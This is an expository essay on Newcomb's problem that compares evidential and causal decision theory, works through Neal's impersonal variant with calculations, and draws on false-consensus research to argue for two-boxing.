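# Impersonal Newcomb Problems and the Case for Two-Boxing

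## Newcomb's problem and the two rules of choice

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when you do not know everything that affects the outcome. Someone has predicted what you will do and arranged the prizes accordingly, and two principles of choice that usually agree then lead to opposite choices. William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem in the early 1960s, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. The dispute since then has been over whether a rational person should consider only what an act causes, or also what it indicates. The impersonal Newcomb problem, a variant introduced in 2026 in which one prediction covers a whole population, is meant to support the causal answer to the original.

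### The two boxes

You face two boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other, which is opaque, holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Some time ago, a predictor examined you. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected you to take both. You know these rules, and you have great confidence in the predictor, which has a long record of correct predictions about other people in your position. Taking only the opaque box is *one-boxing*, and taking both is *two-boxing*.

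Nozick retold the story in a guest contribution to Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), a column in *Scientific American*. His predictor was a "Being", perhaps a graduate student from another planet who measures human brains to check a theory of our psychology. In the 1969 version both boxes were opaque. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, make the $1,000 box transparent, as many writers do, because it simplifies the telling and leaves the structure alone. The payoffs are these:

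| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxers read this table one column at a time. The predictor has already acted, so the million is either in the box or not, and in both cases taking two boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one. An act *dominates* another if it does better in every possible state of the world, and under dominance reasoning you choose the dominant act regardless of how likely the states are. Nozick supported the argument with an example in which the far side of the opaque box is transparent and someone has been looking into it for a week. That person already knows what you will find, and Nozick could not see how this changes your decision problem.

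One-boxers start from the predictor's record. If you take both boxes, the predictor almost certainly foresaw it and you will leave with $1,000. If you take one, it almost certainly foresaw that too, and you will leave with $1 million. The same four payoffs, sorted by whether the predictor is right, show no dominance at all:

| | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| You take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
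| You take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The choice now depends on how probable each column is. If the predictor is reliable, the left column is the likely one whichever act you choose.

Dominance reasoning sometimes fails. A student might argue that, pass or fail, an evening off is more pleasant than an evening of study, and so never study. The mistake is that studying changes the chance of passing. Schmidtz and Wright therefore allow dominance reasoning only where the probability of each column does not depend on the act. In the first Newcomb table it does depend on the act in one sense, because the box is probably full given that you one-box. Nozick had considered the rule that dominance applies only when states and acts are probabilistically independent, but he rejected it. He concluded that what matters is whether the act *influences* the state. The dominance argument still holds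 if the act merely changes our estimate of the state.

The two arguments conflict only if the details of the problem are right, and Neal (2026) specifies them in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. Radford Neal is a statistician at the University of Toronto who devised the impersonal variant. In his statement of the standard problem, the predictor fills the boxes first and you then get ample time to think, since any thinking you did earlier might have influenced the prediction. Several of Gardner's correspondents saw that this timing matters. They would try to settle on one box if the predictor was still watching them deliberate, and would take both if it had finished before they began. You play once, you care only about your own winnings, and each extra dollar is worth as much to you as the last. The other players can't all be perfectly rational, because they would then all make the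 same choice and predicting it would take no skill.

### What each rule computes

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT), which Richard Jeffrey developed in the 1960s, is the rule of choosing the act whose performance would be the best news about what you will get. *Causal decision theory* (CDT), which Allan Gibbard, William Harper, David Lewis and others worked out in reply to problems like Newcomb's, is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected effects, ignoring what the act merely indicates. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, puts the formulas side by side, and they differ in one place. For an act A and states of the world S that A cannot influence:

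EDT: V(A) = sum over S of Pr(S | A) × payoff of A in S

CDT: U(A) = sum over S of Pr(S) × payoff of A in S

Pr(S | A) is the probability of S given that you do A. Pr(S) is the probability of S without that supposition.

Let R be the predictor's accuracy, the same for people who take one box and people who take two. If you one-box, the box is full with probability R. If you two-box, it is full only when the predictor has erred, which has probability 1 − R. So:

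V(one box) = R × 1,000,000 + (1 − R) × 0 = 1,000,000R

V(two boxes) = (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000R

Neal, Huttegger, and Schmidtz and Wright all use R = 0.9. At that figure, the expected payoff is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 (0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000) for two-boxing, so EDT favours one-boxing.

The predictor does not have to be nearly that accurate. EDT favours one-boxing whenever 1,000,000R exceeds 1,001,000 − 1,000,000R, which gives R > 0.5005. Many of Gardner's readers did the same calculation in 1973 and saw no remaining puzzle. For a large prize M and a small prize K, the threshold is 1/2 + K/2M, which is close to 1/2 here because the prizes are so unequal. Neal points out that even if the large prize were only ten times the small one, any R above 0.55 would be enough. Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes if the predictor were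 only 60% accurate. Neal thinks he was wrong about how people would choose, and EDT does not support the presumption either, since at R = 0.6 it values one-boxing at $600,000 and two-boxing at $401,000.

For CDT, let p be your probability that the million is in the box, before you suppose anything about what you will do.

U(one box) = p × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × 0 = 1,000,000p

U(two boxes) = p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = 1,000,000p + 1,000

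Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever p is. R does not appear in either line, so CDT favours two-boxing however accurate the prediction is. This is the dominance argument restated with probabilities.

R can still affect p, but this doesn't change which act CDT recommends. Suppose R is 0.9 and you think it 90% likely that you will take both boxes. The box is then full with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so one-boxing is worth $180,000 and two-boxing $181,000. For someone who thinks it 90% likely that they will take one box, p is 0.82 and the values are $820,000 and $821,000. The second person has reason to be more optimistic about the contents of the box, but according to CDT both have the same reason to take both boxes, which is the extra $1,000. A causal decision theorist accepts that one-boxing is evidence of a full box but denies that producing this evidence is a way of getting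 the money.

### Frequencies and the chooser's own probabilities

An accuracy of 0.9 can mean how often an outside observer has seen the predictor be right over thousands of rounds, or how likely you think it is that the predictor is right about you. Your own probability has to take into account things you know about yourself that the observer's record doesn't contain. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that writers on the subject call their probabilities subjective without saying how these relate to the objective ones. William Bamberger, an economist, raised this worry earlier in a letter to Gardner. He wrote that the one-boxer compares the average winnings of two groups of people, when the question is what a given individual would get from each choice. Nozick replied that the difficulty lies in working out the probabilities for that individual.

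Neal deals with this by stating two separate requirements. The first, the *accuracy condition*, concerns the record. The predictor must be right with the same probability R about one-boxers and about two-boxers:

Pr_o(predicted one | takes one) = Pr_o(predicted two | takes two) = R

The subscript o marks an observer's probabilities, which rest on things like past frequencies. A predictor can have a high overall success rate without EDT favoring one-boxing. Suppose 90% of a population take both boxes and the predictor writes "two boxes" for everybody. It is right 90% of the time, but it is always wrong about one-boxers, and the opaque box is always empty. EDT would then value one-boxing at nothing and two-boxing at $1,000. Schmidtz and Wright cite a related caution from the philosopher Isaac Levi that even if 90% of the people whom the predictor expects to one-box do so, it does not follow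 that the predictor expected 90% of the one-boxers to one-box. EDT's formulas require the second figure.

The *belief condition* concerns you. With everything you know about yourself, you must still give probability R to the prediction being right, whichever act you suppose yourself to perform:

Pr_s(prediction right | you take one, and B) = Pr_s(prediction right | you take two, and B) = R

Here s marks your subjective probabilities, and B is all your relevant knowledge, including where you live, whether you hated your decision theory course, which arguments you have just remembered and which way you were inclined a minute ago. Given your act, none of this knowledge may make the predictor seem more or less reliable in your case. To let real situations qualify, Neal allows the probabilities in both conditions to differ slightly from R.

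The belief condition is the one EDT relies on directly, because EDT uses your own probabilities, conditional on the act and on everything you know. The calculation with 0.9 used the observer's frequencies instead, which is legitimate only because the belief condition makes them equal to your own probabilities.

A predictor's accuracy across a population can differ from the probability that a particular player should give to its being right, as an example from Neal shows. Suppose everyone chooses at random, half of the population taking one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell perfectly which half a person belongs to, and it predicts one box for the first half and two for the second. Four in five of those who end up one-boxing come from the first half, so the predictor is right about 80% of them, and the same holds for two-boxers. The accuracy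 condition is therefore satisfied with R = 0.8. But suppose you have just decided to take one box with probability 0.8. You can infer that the predictor put you in the first half and that the million is there, so its prediction is certain to be right if you take one box and wrong if you take two. EDT then values one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,001,000, so it agrees with CDT that you should take both boxes. Nozick ruled out such players by having the predictor leave the box empty for anyone it expects to randomise, a restriction that Neal finds unmotivated.

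A well-known attempt to reconcile the theories also depends on the belief condition. In Huttegger's reconstruction, Ellery Eells and Jeffrey argued that some *common cause* in your mind must lead both to the prediction and to your choice. If you are rational, that cause works through your beliefs and desires, and by the end of your deliberation you know what those are. This knowledge *screens off* the act from the prediction, so your act gives you no further evidence about the box, and EDT ends up favouring two boxes, as CDT does. Neal observes that this argument's assumption that all the players are rational yields probabilities that break the belief condition. On that reading, Eells and Jeffrey argued that a sufficiently self-aware person never faces Newcomb's problem, rather than solving it. Huttegger, who tries to improve on their argument, still finds conflict between the theories when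 a decision maker expects not to be fully effective as an agent.

The belief condition can also fail for a more ordinary reason. If the predictor is right about nine people in ten, you may suspect that something unusual about you makes you one of the people it gets wrong. Neal concedes that this suspicion is harder to sustain when accuracy is very high, but argues that the belief condition can hold at moderate accuracy too. Anyone who proposes a realistic Newcomb problem has to show that the condition holds in it.

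### A divided profession

Both sides accept the arithmetic but still disagree about what to choose. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports that, of the 1,071 academic philosophers who answered the question in the 2020 poll, 39% accepted or leaned toward two boxes, 31% accepted or leaned toward one box, and 31% gave some other answer. A further 714 respondents skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. Among the 48 decision theorists who answered, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% one. Studying the problem may lead people to two-boxing, or people with causal intuitions may be more likely to take up decision theory; the figures are consistent with both explanations. One-boxing was more popular among Gardner's readers, where 89 of the first 148 who wrote in with an answer would have taken one box and 37 both.

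More calculation is unlikely to change anyone's mind, because the two camps disagree about which calculation matters. So people on both sides have looked for simpler cases with the same structure, in which nearly everyone agrees on what to do. In Nozick's case, a man may have inherited a fatal disease from his father, along with a taste for scholarship. He avoids an academic career because choosing one would be evidence that he inherited the disease. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". Sjölander uses a similar medical case and describes it as relatively uncontroversial, and Newcomb's problem as far more controversial.

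Nozick saw early that this gap in clarity is a difficulty, because whatever makes one case easy and the other hard might also be a reason to decide them differently. He therefore held that anyone who offers a clear parallel must explain why the hard case is less clear, and that the explanation must not give a reason to decide the two cases differently. He applied this requirement to one-boxers too, for instance to a reader who thought Newcomb's problem equivalent to a game in which the human moves first and in the open.

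Inherited disease is very different from a problem with boxes and a predictor, which leaves a lot to explain, so Neal wants a closer case. The impersonal problem keeps the boxes, the money and the prediction, but changes whom the prediction is about.

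## A problem with one prediction for everyone

The predictor in an impersonal Newcomb problem estimates what share of some population would take only the opaque box, without examining anyone. If the estimate is more than half, the predictor puts $1 million in every participant's opaque box, and if it is less than half, the predictor leaves them all empty. The sums of money, the two options and the order of events are the same as in the standard problem.

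Neal writes q for the share of the population that would one-box. Participants are told only a number R, between 0.5 and 1, and that q equals either R or 1 − R. If R = 0.8, then either 80% of people would one-box and your opaque box is full, or 20% would and it is empty. Neal ignores the possibility that q is exactly one half, which would be a very unlikely coincidence. You also need what you consider good grounds for believing the announcement, and Neal suggests that a friend you trust has examined the evidence and vouched for it.

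A predictor that predicts the majority's choice for everyone is right about everyone who makes that choice and wrong about everyone else, so its accuracy is 100% for one act and 0% for the other. This violates the accuracy condition, which requires the predictor to be right equally often about one-boxers and two-boxers. Neal argues that the belief condition, which EDT relies on, can still hold. An outsider with the full record knows which act the predictor always gets right, but you do not, so you can be unsure whether it is right about you.

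### Finding a proportion that stays true

The predictor cannot just measure q and announce R, because the announcement may change what people do. Many more people might give up a certain $1,000 if they hear that R is 0.95 than if they hear that it is 0.51. The predictor therefore needs a *self-consistent* value, one that still describes the population after people have heard it.

Neal's predictor uses trial and error to find a value of q that matches how people behave. In an invented example, it first guesses that q is 0.3, which makes R 0.7. It samples some people, persuades them that they face an impersonal Newcomb problem with R = 0.7, and watches what they do. 45% of them take one box, which is too far from 30%, so the predictor tries again with a fresh sample and a guess of 0.4, which makes R 0.6. This time 40% take one box. The guess matches the behaviour, so the predictor can now run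 the actual problem with R = 0.6, leaving every opaque box empty.

The search should succeed if the share of one-boxers varies continuously with the announced R. At an announced R of 0.5, even EDT gives no reason to one-box, so nearly everyone should take both boxes and the majority will be far larger than the announced 50%. At an announced R of 1, the majority can't be larger than announced. Somewhere between the two, the size of the majority must equal the announced figure. Neal notes that people's behaviour might jump if they attach special significance to round numbers, but he thinks it is easy to imagine a case where they don't. The only self-consistent R might also lie below 0.5005, where EDT and CDT agree, but he thinks this is unlikely in practice.

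R may also have several self-consistent values. If 90% of the same population would one-box on hearing that R is 0.9, the predictor could use that number instead, and every box would be full.

Neal's continuity assumption also guarantees a self-consistent value at which most people take both boxes, though he does not draw this conclusion. The share of two-boxers starts above the announced R and must meet it somewhere. The assumption does not guarantee such a value for a one-boxing majority, because the share of one-boxers starts below the announced R and may stay below it. A participant who knows how the predictor searches therefore has some reason to suspect that the boxes are empty, before considering anything about themselves. The strength of that reason depends on how people actually behave, which nobody has measured.

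The search also requires lying. The people in the first samples have to believe that q is either R or 1 − R, but the predictor doesn't yet know whether this is true, so it must give them, or the friends they rely on, fraudulent evidence. Asking people what they would do is no substitute because, as Neal says of the standard problem, answers to hypothetical questions often differ from behaviour in real situations. The predictor also can't tell the first samples that it doesn't yet know q, because they would then face a different decision from the one it wants to study.

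The deception ends once the predictor finds a self-consistent value, because what it tells participants and what they believe are then both true. Later participants may well suspect that they are still part of the trial, so the predictor would have to offer them some guarantee that they are not. Neal doesn't expect anyone to run such an experiment, given the cost and the ethics. His argument requires only that it be possible without aliens or future technology.

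### What your own choice tells you

Suppose you know the set-up and the value of R, but nothing else relevant. You can then calculate the probability that the box is full from two assumptions. The first is that you initially consider the two possible values of q equally likely. The second is *typicality*, which means that you can treat your choice as a random draw from the population's choices. The chance that you will one-box is then 0.8 if 80% of the population would, and 0.2 if 20% would.

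With R = 0.8, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the box is full once you have taken one box:

Pr(full | one box) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

The probability that the box is empty once you have taken both works out the same way:

Pr(empty | both boxes) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

If we replace 0.8 with R and 0.2 with 1 − R, both answers equal R, so the belief condition holds exactly.

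Counting people makes the result easier to understand. Imagine 100 people from a population in which 80% one-box and 100 from a population in which 20% do. Of the 100 one-boxers in the combined group, 80 come from the first population, where the boxes are full. Of the 100 two-boxers, 80 come from the second, where the boxes are empty. If you had no idea which population you belonged to, you could guess from your own choice and be right 80% of the time. The actual problem has only one population, and the other represents a possibility you can't rule out.

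Psychologists know the same calculation from experiments with urns. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, describe a person who has one of two urns in front of them but doesn't know which. One urn has 60% blue chips and the other has 40%. Drawing a single blue chip raises the probability that it is the mostly blue urn from 0.5 to 0.6. This is Neal's derivation with R = 0.6 and your choice as the chip. Even with urns, according to Krueger and Clement, subjects typically still think the probability is 0.5 after the first draw.

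EDT now recommends one-boxing, for the same reason as in the standard problem. At R = 0.8, taking one box has an expected value of 0.8 × $1,000,000 = $800,000, and taking both has an expected value of 0.2 × $1,001,000 + 0.8 × $1,000 = $201,000.

CDT recommends two-boxing because what other people chose, or would choose, has already settled whether the million is there. If you start out thinking the million is as likely to be there as not, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. Taking both is still worth $1,000 more whatever you come to believe about q. In this version it is particularly hard to imagine that your choice affects what is already in the box, because the predictor never tried to find out anything about you and based its estimate of q on other people.

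### Uneven odds and partial typicality

Neal works out only the case where the odds are even and you regard yourself as fully typical. The calculations below go beyond his paper, and they separate two questions he treats together: whether the belief condition holds and whether EDT and CDT disagree.

Taking one box multiplies your odds that the box is full by R/(1 − R), and taking both divides them by the same number, which is 4 when R = 0.8. Suppose you had some reason to think, before considering your own choice, that q was 0.8 with probability 0.9. Your odds that the box is full are then 9 to 1. One-boxing raises them to 36 to 1, a probability of 0.973, and two-boxing lowers them to 2.25 to 1, a probability of 0.692. The belief condition fails badly, because after two-boxing you give a probability of only 0.308 to the prediction being right, when it should be 0.8. But EDT still recommends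 one-boxing. The table shows the results for other starting probabilities, all with R = 0.8.

| Probability of a full box before you consider your choice | After taking one box | After taking both | EDT value of one box | EDT value of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.308 | 0.027 | $307,692 | $28,027 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | $800,000 | $201,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.973 | 0.692 | $972,973 | $693,308 |
| 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.961 | $997,481 | $962,165 |
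| 0.9999 | 0.99998 | 0.9996 | $999,975 | $1,000,600 |

EDT changes its recommendation only in the last row. It recommends one-boxing whenever a full box is more than 0.001 more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing, where 0.001 is the small prize divided by the large one. At R = 0.8, this holds unless your starting probability is above about 0.9997 or below about 0.0003. A participant who suspects the box is empty because of how the predictor searches is very unlikely to be that certain.

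The row for 0.9 is also odd for EDT. A two-boxer in that position thinks the million is probably there and that they will probably leave with $1,001,000. EDT still recommends one-boxing, because it would be even better news. Someone who finds this advice reasonable at even odds may find it less reasonable here, though the arithmetic behind it is the same.

Typicality can also come in degrees. Let t be your credence that you are typical, and suppose that if you aren't, your choice is like a coin flip that has nothing to do with q. From even odds:

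Pr(full | one box) = tR + (1 − t)/2

Pr(full | both boxes) = t(1 − R) + (1 − t)/2

The difference between them is t(2R − 1), so EDT recommends one-boxing when

t(2R − 1) > 0.001

At R = 0.8 this means t > 1/600, so two-boxing has the higher expected value under EDT only if you are more than 99.8% sure that your choice is unrelated to everyone else's. If you think there is a 50% chance that you are typical, the box is full with probability 0.65 after one-boxing and 0.35 after two-boxing, and the expected values are $650,000 for one-boxing and $351,000 for two-boxing. The belief condition fails again, because you now think the prediction has a 0.65 probability of being right, not 0.8.

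Much of this robustness comes from the large ratio between the prizes. If the large prize were only ten times the small one, t(2R − 1) would have to exceed 0.1, and at R = 0.8 your credence that you were typical would have to exceed one in six. With the usual amounts, EDT and CDT disagree in a far wider range of cases than the belief condition covers. This helps Neal, who concedes that participants might often violate the condition in practice. A critic has to show that your choice provides almost no evidence about q, not just less than Neal assumed.

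But real people know more than the set-up and the value of R. You know a great deal about yourself, and some of it may bear on whether you choose as others do. Psychologists have argued for decades, in settings other than Newcomb problems, about whether your own choice is evidence of what other people choose.

### The case for treating yourself as a sample of one

In *The "False Consensus Effect"*, Ross, Greene and House (1977) found that people tend to see their own responses as relatively common. In the best-known of their studies, they asked Stanford students to walk around campus wearing a large sign, which in one version read "Repent". Those who agreed estimated on average that about 62% of students would do the same, while those who refused estimated that 29% would agree. The two groups can't both be right, and psychologists took the gap as proof of an egocentric bias.

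Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, began to object to this in 1989. *A message from psychologists to economists* (Dawes, 1999) restates the argument with chips in a bag. Two people each draw a chip to estimate the proportion of blue ones, and one draws blue while the other draws red. If neither knows the other's draw, their best estimates should differ, and neither person is biased. If a single draw should not change an estimate, then neither should a second or a third, and someone could draw 100,000 chips without learning anything. A student who has agreed to wear the sign has likewise seen one draw from the population of Stanford students, and it was a "yes".

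The obvious objection is that you did not select yourself at random. Dawes replies by asking why your own response should tell you any more or less about the students at Stanford than the previous subject's would. You would certainly revise your estimate a little on hearing what that person did, so anyone who wants to disregard their own response needs a reason to think their case is different.

To persuade his colleagues, Dawes used a small example in which three people answer two yes-or-no questions. On both questions two people agree and the same third person dissents. If everyone guesses that half the group said yes to each question, the mean squared error is 1/36. If everyone instead guesses 5/9 where they themselves said yes and 4/9 where they said no, the error falls to 2/81. His colleagues accepted this, but only because each person made up a third of the group, so each answer helped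 to *cause* the group's average. They thought the effect would vanish in a large group. Dawes replied that the correlation between individual answers and group averages doesn't depend on the size of the group. His colleagues' reactions are instructive for Newcomb's problem because they recognised the evidence only when they could attach a causal story to it.

In the impersonal problem, your choice can't affect the predictor's estimate, because the predictor has already made it. If Dawes is right, your choice is still evidence about q. A causal decision theorist can accept this, since CDT is compatible with one-boxing being good news about the box. Without the inference Dawes defends, EDT and CDT would not conflict here.

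In the three-person example, the two members of the majority gain from relying on their own answers, while the dissenter does worse than they would by guessing one half. In an impersonal problem with R = 0.8, one person in five is in the dissenter's position. If most of the population would two-box, every one-boxer will have taken their own choice as a sign of a full box and will find it empty. The inference is still a good bet for someone who doesn't know whether they are in the majority.

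There is also some evidence that people can predict others' answers from their own in practice. Dawes reports a study he published with Matthew Mulford in 1996, in which students in Oregon estimated how most Berkeley students had answered items from a personality questionnaire. Their predictions were quite accurate when they expected the majority to agree with them, but had no accuracy when they expected it to differ. Students who were more inclined to assume agreement were also more accurate overall. Stephen Hoch found that consumers gave their own responses too little weight when predicting the answers to a consumer survey.

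### How well people judge their own typicality

Dawes shows that some inference from yourself to others is rational, but not that people make it rationally. He accepts that a truly false consensus can occur when people give their own response more weight than somebody else's. Krueger and Clement tested for this in three experiments and found it each time.

In the second of these, 97 students said whether they agreed with the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly" and estimated how many other people would. They also learned how one other person, supposedly picked at random, had answered. Statistically, the two answers should count equally. But the students' own answers shifted their final estimates by 21 percentage points, and the other person's by less than 10. In the third experiment, subjects read about the study with the sign and had to imagine that 20 randomly chosen students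 had all agreed to wear it. Those who would have worn it themselves gave estimates about 15 points higher than those who would not. With that much other evidence, one more answer should have shifted the estimate by less than 5 points.

In the impersonal problem, R limits how much participants should infer from their own choice. At R = 0.8, that choice should shift their odds that the box is full by a factor of 4. Someone who starts from even odds and feels almost certain after one-boxing that the box is full has given their choice too much weight. This violates the belief condition, as does giving the choice no weight.

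The first experiment produced the most awkward finding for typicality. Krueger and Clement had 122 undergraduates respond to 40 statements from a personality inventory and then estimate how many people in general would agree with each. The students differed a good deal in how well their own answers matched the majority's. To be accurate, the more representative students should have relied more on their own answers, but the correlation between how representative students were and how much they generalised from themselves was 0.003, effectively zero. Explaining the bias to them did not eliminate it, and neither did showing them the true percentage after every estimate. Still, if they had not generalised from themselves, they would have lost what little accuracy they had.

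So feeling typical is a poor guide to whether you are, and it misleads unusual people most. SPSP, a society of social psychologists, says the false consensus effect is much more pronounced among people in the minority. Expertise doesn't seem to prevent it. In *False Consensus Effect*, an overview of the research, Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári mention a 2024 study in which lobbyists' and journalists' perceptions of public opinion systematically reflected their own views. They also mention an older explanation, that people mostly associate with others of similar background and values. This could distort the starting odds too, because if you have discussed Newcomb's problem with friends, their opinions are probably a skewed sample.

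These studies looked at personality, attitudes and odd requests, and none involved a million-dollar decision that people could think over at length. People may well be better, or worse, at judging how typical they are when they have reasoned their way to a choice.

### Reasons for thinking yourself atypical

If feelings about how typical you are are unreliable, facts about yourself may be a better guide, and the group you belong to seems to matter. An online post, *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, draws on the PhilPapers survey and reports that philosophers and atheists lean towards two boxes, while theists and members of the forum Less Wrong lean towards one. If the predictor picks a philosopher from the general public, that philosopher might conclude that their own choice is weak evidence of what the public would choose.

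That doesn't follow from the difference alone. It depends on whether the group's rate of one-boxing would be higher if the population's were higher. As an invented example, suppose that 50% of philosophers would one-box if 80% of the public would, and 20% of philosophers would if 20% of the public would. If the two cases start out equally likely, a philosopher who takes one box should believe that it is full with probability 0.5/0.7, or 0.71. One who takes both should give a full box a probability of 0.5/1.3, or 0.38. EDT therefore still recommends one box by a wide margin, even though the philosopher isn't typical and the belief condition fails. A philosopher's choice would provide no evidence only if philosophers would choose in the same proportions whatever the public did.

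A group's responses can also be negatively correlated with the population's. When Hoch asked MBA students to predict the consumer survey, their own responses were negatively related to the consumers'. If you have credence t that you are typical and credence s that you are a contrarian, who one-boxes with probability 1 − q, the condition for EDT to recommend one-boxing becomes (t − s)(2R − 1) > 0.001. If you think the two are equally likely, the evidence cancels out and EDT recommends taking both boxes. This threatens the disagreement between the theories more than mere doubt about being typical does, because it doesn't require near-certainty about anything.

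Private knowledge raises similar doubts. Neal gives two examples for the standard problem. You might think that a childhood among fringe religious beliefs shaped your reasoning, or you might come up with a clever argument for two-boxing while deliberating and suppose that few others have thought of it. In the standard problem, the predictor can limit such doubts by not revealing how it sorts people. It is less able to do this in the impersonal problem, where there is only one group and you know you are in it. Neal admits that this might make the belief condition hard to satisfy.

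He suggests that the predictor choose its population carefully. A class of students who all know one another would be a bad choice, and philosophy students in general would not be ideal, because participants might already have a good idea of q. "Canadians who have purchased a can of tomato soup in the last week" would be better. The predictor could also exclude people unusual enough to doubt that they were typical, and it could choose not to reveal exactly which population it had sampled.

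These measures deal better with ignorance of q than with typicality. Someone who has worked through Bayes' theorem in the deliberation room has good reason to think that most buyers of tomato soup wouldn't do the same, and the predictor can't exclude everyone who thinks carefully without making the problem pointless. They can still treat their choice as evidence if they think that whatever moves careful people towards one box also moves the others that way, even slightly. If they think it is just as likely to move the others towards two boxes, EDT gives them no reason to give up the $1,000.

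## How predicting a group differs from predicting a person

The predictor examines you in the standard problem but not in the impersonal one. How much this matters depends on how the predictor uses the examination. Neal suggests that a predictor using present-day methods would put you into a category, then predict your choice from how often people in that category have taken one box or two. If so, the standard problem is a case of *category prediction*, and both predictors rely on other people's choices. The only difference is that the standard predictor keeps separate figures for each category of people.

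The categories can be mundane. One of Neal's consists of people who were born in North America, have never taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. Four yes-or-no attributes give 16 categories. An attribute can help with prediction without influencing the choice. Height probably has little effect on how people reason about the boxes, but it is correlated with sex, which might have some effect. The method works as long as different kinds of people one-box at different rates. Neal thinks it would be a coincidence if they didn't, since groups also differ in their fondness for popcorn and their skill at backgammon.

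### Equal accuracy for both kinds of chooser

Three numbers describe each category. Its share of the population is w, the proportion of its members who would one-box is q, and the probability that the predictor writes "one box" for a member is p. The predictor measures w and q and is free to choose p. To meet the accuracy condition, it has to choose the p's so that both of these fractions equal R, where each sum runs over all the categories:

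Accuracy about one-boxers = sum of (w × q × p) / sum of (w × q)

Accuracy about two-boxers = sum of (w × (1 − q) × (1 − p)) / sum of (w × (1 − q))

The denominators are the shares of the whole population who take one box and who take both. Each numerator is the share who make that choice and whose choice is predicted correctly. We can multiply p by q because, within a category, the prediction doesn't depend on which member is choosing.

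Neal works through a case with two categories. A large group makes up 80% of the population, and 5% of its members would one-box. A small group makes up the other 20%, and 55% of its members would. Out of 1,000 people:

| | Large group | Small group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 40 | 110 | 150 |
| Take both boxes | 760 | 90 | 850 |

Predicting whatever most of each group does, with p = 0 for the large group and p = 1 for the small one, breaks the accuracy condition because the predictor is more accurate for two-boxers than for one-boxers. It correctly predicts 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73.3%) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89.4%). To make these rates equal, the predictor has to write "one box" for some members of the large group, chosen at random. With p = 0.139 for the large group and p = 1 for the small one, it correctly predicts 77.0% of both one-boxers and two-boxers.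 R = 0.770 is the best it can do with these categories.

Equal accuracy lowers the predictor's overall success rate from 87% to 77%, which is worse than the 85% it would get by predicting "two boxes" for everybody. The predictor now gives a full box to about one in seven members of the large group, nearly all of whom take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000.

To go beyond 0.770, the predictor needs narrower categories in which a larger share of people make the same choice, and these are harder to measure. Twenty yes-or-no attributes produce more than a million categories, and Neal estimates that counting choices in each would take hundreds of millions of participants. A statistical model in which attributes interact only in pairs would need just 231 numbers. The predictor could use such a model to sort people into perhaps ten bands by their estimated chance of one-boxing, and then measure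 the actual rate in each band with a fresh sample. The predictor would also need the same deception and trial and error as the impersonal predictor.

Nobody has built such a predictor. The closest thing to a test comes from the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, who fitted a rule, after the fact, to 40 people's answers to earlier questions. The rule would have correctly identified 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal points out that these figures are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule using the same 40 people.

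### One category or several

If there is only one category, the predictor can't tell people apart, and w and q cancel out of both fractions. Its accuracy is p about one-boxers and 1 − p about two-boxers. These are equal only if p = 0.5, which amounts to tossing a coin and makes R = 0.5 whatever proportion of the population would one-box. The impersonal predictor has p = 1 or p = 0, so it cannot meet the accuracy condition at any R high enough for EDT and CDT to disagree, though the belief condition can still hold.

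This distinction between the two problems depends on where we draw the boundary of the population. Suppose two towns are the same size, and 80% of people would one-box in the first and 20% in the second. The predictor runs an impersonal problem with R = 0.8 in each, so every box is full in the first town and empty in the second. If we combine the records, four in five of all the one-boxers live in the town with full boxes, and four in five of all the two-boxers live in the other, so the accuracy condition holds with R = 0.8 even though the predictor has done nothing new. We can describe the same events as two impersonal problems or as one standard problem in which the examination consists of asking for your address. If you live in one of these towns and have no idea how your neighbours choose, your reasons for taking one box or two are the same under both descriptions.

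Accuracy also rises gradually as categories become more distinct. If two groups of equal size one-box at rates of 51% and 49%, predicting each group's majority choice gives R = 0.51, which is already enough for EDT to favour one-boxing. The equations contain no point at which the predictor stops predicting groups and starts predicting individuals.

A better candidate for a difference in kind is what your choice is evidence of. Suppose the predictor sorts people by a gene variant, and you know how often carriers and non-carriers one-box but not whether you are a carrier. Your choice is then evidence about whether you carry the variant, whereas in the impersonal problem it is evidence only about other people. Category prediction allows both kinds of inference, and someone who finds two-boxing obvious in the impersonal problem because "the prediction isn't about me" might not find it obvious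 in the gene case.

Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, give a reason for treating the cases differently. They argue that one-boxing is rational because a rational person's states of mind cohere over time. Your psychological make-up at the interview leads to both the prediction and your eventual choice, so they count the whole sequence as a single decision. They compare it to a golf swing, where the follow-through matters even though the ball has already gone, because nobody can swing properly while planning to stop at the ball. But they agree that if a contestant falls ill and sends a friend who was never interviewed, the friend should take both boxes.

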